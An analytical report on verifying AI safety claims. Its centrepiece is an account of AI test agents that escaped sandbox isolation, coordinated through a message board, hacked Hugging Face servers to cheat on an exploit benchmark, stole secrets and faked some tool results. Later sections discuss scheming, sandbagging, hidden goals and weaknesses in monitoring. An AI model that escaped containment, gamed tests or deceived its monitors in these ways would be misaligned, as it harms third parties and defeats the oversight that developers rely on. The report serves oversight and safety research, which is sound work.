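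OpenAI holds all these records, so it would have to send their hashes to someone outside the company as it creates them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, may provide a partial check. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, under an agreement announced in November, METR is to assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward).

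### The July incident as a test of containment

OpenAI set those targets after its containment had failed. In July it was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were meant to have no contact with the internet or with each other. They exchanged messages through a shared internal service, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

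OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a table of events timed to the minute, from which a reader can calculate most of the five measurements:

| Interval | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internet access to the alert that led to the shutdown | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| First data taken from Hugging Face to that alert | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03 | 8.3 days |
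| Alert to the first stopped runs | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Alert to the shutdown of the last known copy in the model family | 19 July, 12:03 | 29 July | About 10 days |

About 98% of the time between the first internet access and the first stopped run passed before that alert. In the remaining five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store in OpenAI's research systems. By then, Hugging Face had found the intrusion, cut off access and announced it publicly.

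OpenAI had also had warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call investigated and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI detected the problem in June if an alarm is enough to count as detection, but nobody with the power to act understood the problem until 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the state's lawsuit.

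Agent activity crashed the shared service late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the next evening and had a rebuilt version running within five and a half hours, but agents were on the internet again less than two days later. A company that measured only the time to restore service would have counted this recovery as a success.

Classifying the incident was part of the difficulty. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Drills that assume an outside intruder may not prepare staff for an intrusion caused by the company's own test.

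In a smaller incident that month, the delay came at the same stage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a cyber test on 25 July in which models from OpenAI and another company acted outside the permitted network. In an account of tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI noticed the activity on 28 July because of unusual data transfers, contained it within roughly an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August.

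### What the August reports relied on

OpenAI published its report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a joint investigation the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages.

OpenAI had by far the larger set of records. It could combine alerts and system logs with transcripts, and it reviewed the reasoning in millions of past training and test runs. It also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its main findings. OpenAI established the link to Hugging Face by comparing its evidence with the victim's. It found stolen credentials in files its agents had left on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. This is some of the strongest evidence in either report because the two companies collected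 it separately.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, all supplied by OpenAI. The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated the time of each action and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. To test for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

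The two reports agree on the main events. METR counts about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. It says roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI also attributes most of the activity to the research model. Because METR got its records from OpenAI, this agreement is better evidence that OpenAI read the records correctly than that the records were complete.

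OpenAI describes the agents' attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. METR thinks the agents had already found a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked, so that it would not disqualify them. OpenAI wasn't running the check that could have disqualified them. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

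The reports also seem to conflict about tampering. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. METR found that agents had faked the results of some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, all in small and obvious experiments. Both can be true if the log correctly recorded a false result that the tool had returned. A hash chain would have preserved that false result, and an investigator would have needed a separate record from the tool's side to notice it.

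METR could not rule out subtler tampering. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the message board before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so they could have altered it before it was copied, though the investigators think this unlikely. The investigators also saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July. The transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of them. METR reports that these AI analysts made errors that people took some time to catch, and that it couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

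The terms were also narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, four more than originally planned, and answered seven agreed questions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model access. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information other than a broad description of the terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, while METR's private report had over 100. METR states that the report mentions any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected judgment calls in drafting.

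A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes. METR praises OpenAI for sharing so much while its own inquiry was still under way. Both views are reasonable. The report is good evidence about what the agents did and thought, but readers have only OpenAI's account of why it took so long to notice. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the public doesn't know whether the board committee responsible for safety had heard about the earlier sandbox failures.

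### Testing a proposed cause by resampling

Logs can show what the agents did, but not what would have happened if something had been different. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. It found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. But unsolved tasks also keep agents working longer, which gives them more time to find the board, so these figures can't separate the effect of impossible tasks from the effect of extra time.

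Resampling can test what leads an agent to look for other agents. As in section four's test of the shopping agent, an investigator restores the agent's stored state from just before the critical decision, runs it forward from there several hundred times and counts how often it looks for other agents. Then she changes one thing and repeats the count. For example, she might add a line to the instructions saying that the task may be impossible and that the agent can report this and stop.

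Suppose the agent looks for other agents in 60 of 500 continuations from the original state and in 15 of 500 with the added line. Using the formula from section four, *z* is about 5.4, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If she instead removes the other agents' messages and the rate hardly changes, the messages probably weren't the cause at that point in the run.

The result depends on the point from which the investigator restores the run. An agent that has already written three pages about its plan to cheat will probably continue with it whatever the investigator changes. Restoring from an earlier point avoids this, but few continuations may then reach the behaviour. The edit may also affect the model's behaviour by making the context unusual, so the investigator should make a harmless edit of the same length as a control.

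In a related experiment after the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with the system prompt and harness from its products. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task dropped by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It changed the prompt and harness together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. OpenAI also names the ChatGPT harness in one passage of its report and the harness for Codex, its programming agent, in another, so it isn't entirely clear which one it tested.

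Nobody outside OpenAI could resample the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Disabling a dangerous model is sensible containment, but it also prevents the most direct test of what went wrong. One compromise would be to keep a sealed copy that investigators could run on isolated machines.

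### The safeguards OpenAI described in November

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI described how it now protects models from training to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring covers all internal uses involving tools. This closes a gap, as Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has acknowledged its monitors of model reasoning did not run on the July tests. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that environments for training frontier models no longer have live internet access and now have several layers of isolation.

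OpenAI also disclosed that these defences had failed once while it was still strengthening them. On 20 September, a research model in training got past network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. This response was much stronger than the one in June, but the breach means that the hardening announced in August had not yet made containment reliable. An outsider would want to know how long the model had access before anybody noticed.

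Control Room, a system OpenAI announced on 9 November, is easier to test. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job needs an ID from this central service, and the software that runs the models checks the ID before producing output. Once someone orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails. An assessor could check these claims in an afternoon by ordering stops at random, switching the service off and trying to run a job without an ID.

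The 35 seconds cover only the last step. In July, OpenAI needed more than five hours after the alert to begin stopping runs, and Control Room would have saved very little of that time unless staff had decided sooner. If OpenAI meets all its targets exactly, an agent can continue for about an hour after monitoring first flags a concern. In July, Hugging Face's systems returned confidential data three minutes after an agent uploaded the file that caused the leak. Stopping a model's output also doesn't stop programs it has already started.

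OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An assessor could check this by replaying the July transcripts, in their original order, through the August version of the monitor. She would also need to run the monitor on ordinary transcripts to count false alarms, and on incidents that OpenAI had not studied while improving it, because it is easy to build a detector for an attack one has already seen. Even a correct alert would have helped only if the people who received it acted on it, and in June they let the test continue.

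### Evidence about a whole society's resilience

Claims about the resilience of a whole society, which is OpenAI's broader sense of the term, are much harder to test. A company can break its own servers on purpose, but nobody can release a pathogen to find out whether a country would cope. Each society is unique, so there is no control group. A defence that worked against last year's models may also fail against next year's.

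Governments test their resilience by holding exercises. In 2016 the UK ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic, and officials concluded that the country's preparations would not cope with a severe one. This was useful evidence of weakness, but a good result would have been less convincing, because officials in an exercise don't fall ill or run out of real equipment.

Another approach is to score a country's laws, laboratories and plans. The Global Health Security Index did this in October 2019 and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both then had high death rates from COVID-19. But a later analysis, which adjusted for population age and unreported deaths, found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. The index may have measured something real, but its ranking was a poor forecast for those two countries.

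Accidents sometimes provide a natural test of resilience. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Several US airlines recovered within a day or two, while Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Such comparisons are useful because many organisations suffer the same fault at once, but nobody chooses the fault, and it may have little in common with an attack by AI agents.

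Testing one defence at a time is more practical. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 DNA suppliers had shipped them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in an unannounced test of screening. The suppliers responsible for screening can be identified, so the same researchers could repeat the test after those suppliers made changes. An improvement would show that dangerous DNA had become harder to buy, but not how quickly hospitals would notice an outbreak.

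## Arguing from evidence to a safety conclusion

Suppose the company with the ransomware test now has a genuine record of 1,000 attempts, an outside rerun with matching results, and monitors that did well in drills. These results don't settle whether its board should release the model. Even four successes in 1,000 may be too many if one of them could shut down a hospital.

A safety case is a written argument that helps the board make a decision based on the results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's sketch of a safety case, the objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Reviewers presume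 that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. A folder of test results or a list of good practices the developer followed doesn't convince them, because neither explains why the results are good enough.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and OpenAI has its own guidelines for them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI makes them harder to write. AI developers discover much of what a model can do after they have trained it, whereas engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification. A supplier may also update its model after a business that builds on it has finished its safety case.

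### A small safety case for the ransomware safeguards

Engineers often draw safety cases in goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Each claim, called a goal, goes in a rectangle. Arrows lead down from the top goal to the smaller goals that support it, and from those to circles containing the evidence. A parallelogram between the top goal and the smaller ones contains the strategy, which explains how the smaller goals together support the top one. Context and assumptions are attached at the sides.

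The ransomware company's diagram might contain the following:

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | Rectangle | An attacker has less than a 10% chance of getting working ransomware from the public chat service |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The snapshot on sale since 1 September, with its standard filters on |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reasons why 10% is low enough |
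| Strategy | Parallelogram | Combine the chance of success per attempt with the number of attempts |
| Success-rate goal | Rectangle | Fewer than 1% of the testers' attempts succeed |
| Monitoring goal | Rectangle | Staff close an account by its tenth request for ransomware |
| Attacker goal | Rectangle | Real attackers do no better on any attempt than the testers did on average |
| Evidence | A circle under each smaller goal | The 1,000 transcripts; drills with planted accounts; a study of ransomware gangs' skills |
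| Assumption | Oval marked A | Each attacker has one account |

The strategy works because the chance of at least one success in ten attempts can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. If each has a chance below 1%, the chance of at least one success is below 10%.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, some of which are reasons to think a claim is false. For example, an attacker who opens ten accounts gets 100 attempts, and if each has a 1% chance of success, she would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Other defeaters are reasons to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. The missing software library in section four is one of these, because it would make working ransomware look like a failed attempt.

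A sceptic could also cite a finding from developers' own figures. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers with ten tries could get past models' safeguards about half the time. If the tries were independent, that would be about 7% per try, seven times the company's limit. Those figures are for other models and other kinds of attack, so they don't refute the company's claim, but the company should explain why attackers would do so much worse against its own safeguards.

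A company can respond to a defeater by providing new evidence, by narrowing its claim (for instance, to attackers with a single account), or by accepting the remaining doubt and recording why. Narrowing takes the least work, and the board should notice when it happens, because criminals can open several accounts even if the diagram covers only attackers with one.

### How doubts add up

Suppose the company is 95% confident in the success-rate goal, 95% confident in the monitoring goal and 90% confident in the attacker goal. The top goal needs all three. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81%.

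The doubts may not be independent, since unusually skilled attackers might also be good at avoiding the monitors, but this makes little difference here. In the worst case, the doubts never overlap and add up to 5% + 5% + 10% = 20%, so the company can still be at least 80% confident. In the best case, they overlap completely, and the company can be 90% confident.

The number of claims matters much more. With 20 independent claims at 95% each, the company could be only 36% confident that all were true, and without independence the guaranteed minimum would be zero. The strategy can also be wrong, and if the company is only 90% confident that the three goals together establish the top goal, its guaranteed minimum confidence falls from 80% to 70%. The top goal might still be true for reasons outside the argument, so these figures measure how much the argument supports it rather than how likely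 the model is to be safe.

Independence matters far more when a company relies on backup safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers layer safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. If a filter misses 10% of ransomware requests and a monitor also misses 10%, 1% get past both, provided their failures are independent. But if both miss the same disguised requests, as many as 10% get through. A company can check which figure is closer by running the same attacks against both layers together.

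### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. They argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to know and use facts about itself and its deployment. They used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. This argument doesn't require proof that the model's goals are good, which would be much harder to provide.

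Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise relied on public documents. They first read the case separately to avoid groupthink. Then they checked its logic, modelled the system, worked out their own routes to severe harm, weighed the test results, and wrote counter-cases (structured arguments that the conclusion doesn't follow).

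The reviewers found that the top claim was much broader than the argument. It stated that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the argument covered only scheming. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own threshold: a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether the claim covered the bare model or the model with its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees.

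The most damaging criticism is of the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm inside a company. The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which nobody at the company was hiding anything. CrowdStrike released a faulty update in 2024, and an error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so it is a weaker example than they suggest, but the loss from CrowdStrike's update is well above it.

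The reviewers also described routes to harm that need neither ability. In one, a researcher runs a test in a badly configured sandbox with open internet access, and the agent takes credentials and establishes itself outside the sandbox. Less than three months after the review appeared, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials, though nobody has reported losses close to the reviewers' threshold.

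DeepMind's tests were thoughtfully designed but provided less evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests, on covering tracks and evading a classifier, gave DeepMind's claim much support. In another stealth test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

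A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is especially serious here because DeepMind needed to show only that Gemini lacked at least one of two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. If DeepMind were separately 90% confident that each was missing, it could be 99% confident that at least one was, provided the two were independent. Sandbagging would undermine both sets of tests at once, so the combined confidence might be little better than 90%.

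The review lists 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted ten of them, including sandbagging. DeepMind's researchers still expected their conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that the researchers neither measured the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues ask developers to give reviewers:

- the decision the case supports, the exact system and deployment it covers, and which parts of the argument are weakest;
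- the full design of each test, including how the developer chose thresholds and what it did about sandbagging;
- a log of hazards, targets for reducing them, and an account of the risk that remains;
- the changes that would make the case expire;
- access to run tests and read transcripts or, failing that, example logs, monitor output and near-misses.

Under one proposal, a developer that must keep something confidential would acknowledge that the material exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. The company itself would be the author of the argument, since it takes responsibility for the release and criticizing named employees is awkward.

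This verdict is less serious if DeepMind's case was a research exercise, which would not need a hazard log. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case was only research or had supported a release decision, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They also faulted it for departing from a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to develop. Those complaints matter less than their doubts about stealth and sandbagging, which would be serious however the case was structured. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit, and they could find so many faults partly because DeepMind had published its reasoning.

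### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a broader kind of document, the *Risk Report*. In February 2026 it released the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which runs to more than 100 pages and assesses the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's AI systems in several categories. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a schedule of one report every three to six months. According to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report is organised by type of risk and describes the models' capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the overall level of risk as of 15 July.

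Unlike DeepMind, Anthropic withholds part of its argument. The contents list of the February report includes an appendix marked only as redacted. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admits in the August report that monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. The details are only in the unredacted version, because Anthropic wants to keep them out of search engines and future training data. This precaution is reasonable, because a model trained on the details could use them to avoid the monitors. But without them, readers can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

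METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has seen unredacted versions of several of these arguments. It assessed a separate report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

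METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because a few weeks had passed without a known incident, which was not part of the original argument. This is decent evidence that testers had not badly underestimated what the model can do, but poor evidence about sabotage, because a model that planned sabotage could wait.

METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on models that automate research and development. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had shown METR a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version, and had answered more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark which of its judgments depend on this private material, so that readers can tell where they are relying on METR's word.

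Anthropic also planned changes to the section, which METR's updated review takes into account. DeepMind's reviewers wanted this kind of exchange because they had spent weeks reconstructing information that DeepMind could perhaps have sent them in an afternoon.

METR has also tested one of the safeguards, Anthropic's monitoring. According to rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking it and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This test is more useful than a reviewer's opinion because Anthropic can repeat the successful attacks to check that its fixes work.

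According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power since April to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. thezvi writes that the Trust did not request an outside review of the August report.

### Whether tests can rule out hidden goals

A tester can prove that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it. Showing that a model has no hidden goal is much harder, because a model that conceals its goal throughout a test produces the same transcript as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests therefore can't establish that a model has no hidden goals or won't deceive. They think such tests work well for bias, robustness and the presence of abilities.

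One paper examines 21 laws, guidelines and company policies, and argues that governments increasingly want evidence about hidden properties that current tests can't provide. Its ratings involve a good deal of judgment, and only four of the 21 were checked against the original legal text.

"Cannot" is too strong unless models conceal their goals perfectly. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. A model without one always passes her test, while a model with one passes half the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives a new chance of:

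(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 5.3%

The test has nearly halved her concern. But if a model with a hidden goal would pass 99% of the time, the chance that this model has one only falls to 9.9%. Running more tests helps little if the model recognises all of them. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well models can conceal goals, which researchers can study by planting goals in models during training and counting how many the testers catch. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden goals before release without looking inside the model.

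Barrett and colleagues also note that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three from section two, testers would need about three billion attempts without a failure to show this.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which an outside verifier also examines the model's internals. The developer makes a precise claim, such as that the model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons, and supplies three kinds of evidence:

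- **A linear probe**, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether a prompt is one the model should refuse.
- **Activation patching**, in which researchers alter parts of the model to find out which ones its refusals depend on.
- **A before-and-after comparison**, which checks that the relevant mechanism appeared during safety training.

The verifier reproduces each result inside a trusted execution environment, with a fixed computing budget of perhaps one day on an H100 chip. An independent body sets the minimum scores. For instance, the probe must have at least a 95% chance of ranking a prompt that calls for refusal above one that doesn't. The verifier publishes the outcome even if it can't reproduce the results.

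Earlier results give some reason for optimism. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite an exercise in which teams with interpretability tools and access to the data were better at finding a model's hidden goal than a team with neither. Because the teams differed in both respects, the exercise doesn't show how much the tools helped.

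*Making AI Safety and Resilience Claims Verifiable through Assurance and Replay* takes most seriously the objection that a probe can give perfectly reproducible results and still measure the wrong thing, which would make poor evidence look scientific. Agreement between three methods is meant to make this less likely, but a developer that knows the methods could train a model to pass all three. The paper also suggests that secure hardware can currently handle some of this work for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest models.

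The pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can score on a set of test cases, such as claims about refusals, and ordinary tests already handle those fairly well. A claim like "the model has no hidden goals" can't be scored this way, so the pilot would help least with the claims that motivated it.

Some researchers would avoid the question through AI control, which uses restrictions and monitoring designed to keep the risk low even if the model is misaligned. The company then has to defend a claim about containment, which testers can check with drills and planted violations. Seth and Sankarapu see control as a complement to their proposal. Control is probably the more practical option for now, but OpenAI's containment failures in July and September show that companies can't assume the restrictions will hold.

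### Departures from established safety practice

Some safety engineers think AI developers have borrowed the name "safety case" without most of the practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing their record in other industries. That record is relevant only if developers also adopt the methods behind it.

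The main difference they identify between aerospace and AI safety work is when it begins. Aerospace engineers make decisions throughout a design to reduce the chance of harm, and tests such as simulating a bird strike on a propeller are one step among many. People writing AI safety cases usually start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. In one of their counter-cases, Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that tests of a product can't justify its release without evidence about the organisation that built it and how that organisation controls changes.

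Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards early, choose training data and methods that reduce them, record the remaining risk and who accepted it, and keep the safety case up to date until they retire the system. In their own GSN example, they use evidence from development, deployment and the period after release to argue that each of two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, is controlled. They warn that a safety case without this work can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision without scrutiny.

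This is good advice, but following it won't give AI developers the understanding of failures that older industries have. Engineers know a lot about how propellers break, but nobody yet knows which training decisions would reliably prevent a model from deceiving its developers. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods will be hard to transfer to AI.

They also recommend the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop reducing a risk when the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They suggest using it even for a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, where the harm seems infinite. But no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing the chance of an infinite harm, so a company that took the principle literally could never release the model. Someone would still have to decide how small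 a chance is acceptable.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, made a more basic objection in 2011. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and to read ambiguous results in the system's favour. An inquiry found much the same fault in the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Leveson thought engineers should instead try to show that their system is unsafe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similarly argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

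Defenders of safety cases have partly accepted the point. They now encourage authors to look for defeaters, and they encourage outsiders to write counter-cases. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's case, they followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They are less keen on "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, because authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected them.

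DeepMind's case partly supports both sides. DeepMind's researchers found ten of the 20 defeaters themselves, so the format didn't stop them from looking for faults. But they kept their conclusion without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable, which is roughly what Leveson would have predicted.

There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which practitioners mostly considered safety cases effective. Their approval is a weak answer to Leveson's objection, because practitioners are among the people it is about. A better test would be to plant known faults in several systems, give some reviewers a full safety case and others only the underlying evidence, and count how many faults each group finds.

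## Organising checks inside the company

DeepMind's researchers stood by their safety case even though they had found flaws in it. People who have spent months on a model tend to think it is ready, and their employer usually wants to release it. A company therefore needs one group to make a safety claim, another to challenge it, and a third to check that the challenge took place.

A warning is easy to overrule if it goes only to the people who set the release date. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that, months before the July attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The reporters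 saw these messages. The employees, who are anonymous, say that no new security measures followed.

### The three lines

Most listed companies, and banks especially, divide these jobs according to the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should do the same, building on an earlier paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The first line builds and sells the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second line consists of specialists who help the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which tells the board whether the first two are doing their jobs. At an AI company, the first line would be the researchers training a model, the second would be the safety and security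 teams, and the third would be a small group that does neither kind of work.

Internal auditors report to the board because outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that figure. For example, the risk officer might report that 0.4% of ransomware requests succeed, and the auditor add that the test harness restarted slow attempts and nobody counted those attempts. OpenAI's board particularly needs such information. Not For Private Gain points out that, under agreements with state attorneys general, OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control of safety decisions, so the nonprofit has to answer for choices such as how soon to resume testing after a partial fix.

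AI companies tend not to separate clearly the people who build systems from the people who challenge them. A safety team may design the tests, run them, write up the results and advise on the release, which leaves nobody to challenge the tests. Moving a safety engineer into internal audit creates a similar problem if she then has to check controls she helped design. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest a cooling-off period for such moves. They favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. A young company could also begin with outside auditors, as the British online bank Monzo did in 2018 before bringing most of the work in-house by 2024.

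Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. Studies in other industries have linked it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This is only modest support, since well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors, and auditors know far more about fraud than about deceptive models.

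"Internal audit" can also mean, more loosely, any audit by a company's own staff. The best-known AI example is a process that Deborah Raji and co-authors, mostly at Google, published in 2020. Its auditors first decide what a system is for and whom it could harm, then map the people who built it and the people it affects. They collect the documents, test the system, and then agree with the builders on what to fix, or recommend abandoning the product. The process uses failure modes and effects analysis, a method borrowed from aerospace, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and the likely results.

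Raji's auditors examine one system before launch, while Schuett's examine how the company manages risk in general. If a filter failed on requests written in Welsh, Raji's auditors might discover the failure. Schuett's auditors would find out why the company launched the system after someone had reported the failure.

### One claim from draft to release

The ransomware company from section two could take its claim, that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed, through the following steps:

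| Step | Document | Owner | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the claim | Claim sheet with the eight fields | Head of the chat service | Head of research |
| Plan the test | Test plan, with its hash sent to an outsider | Evaluation lead | Head of safety |
| Run the test | Transcripts and a list of missing runs | Evaluation lead | Head of security |
| Make the argument | Safety case | Head of the chat service | Head of research |
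| Challenge it | Dissenting report | An engineer from another team | Head of safety, once every objection has a written answer |
| Decide | Release memo stating the remaining risk | Chief executive | Heads of research, safety and security, each with a veto |
| Check the process | Audit note | Head of internal audit | The board's audit committee |
| Keep it current | Expiry conditions and incident log | Head of the chat service | Head of safety, every month |

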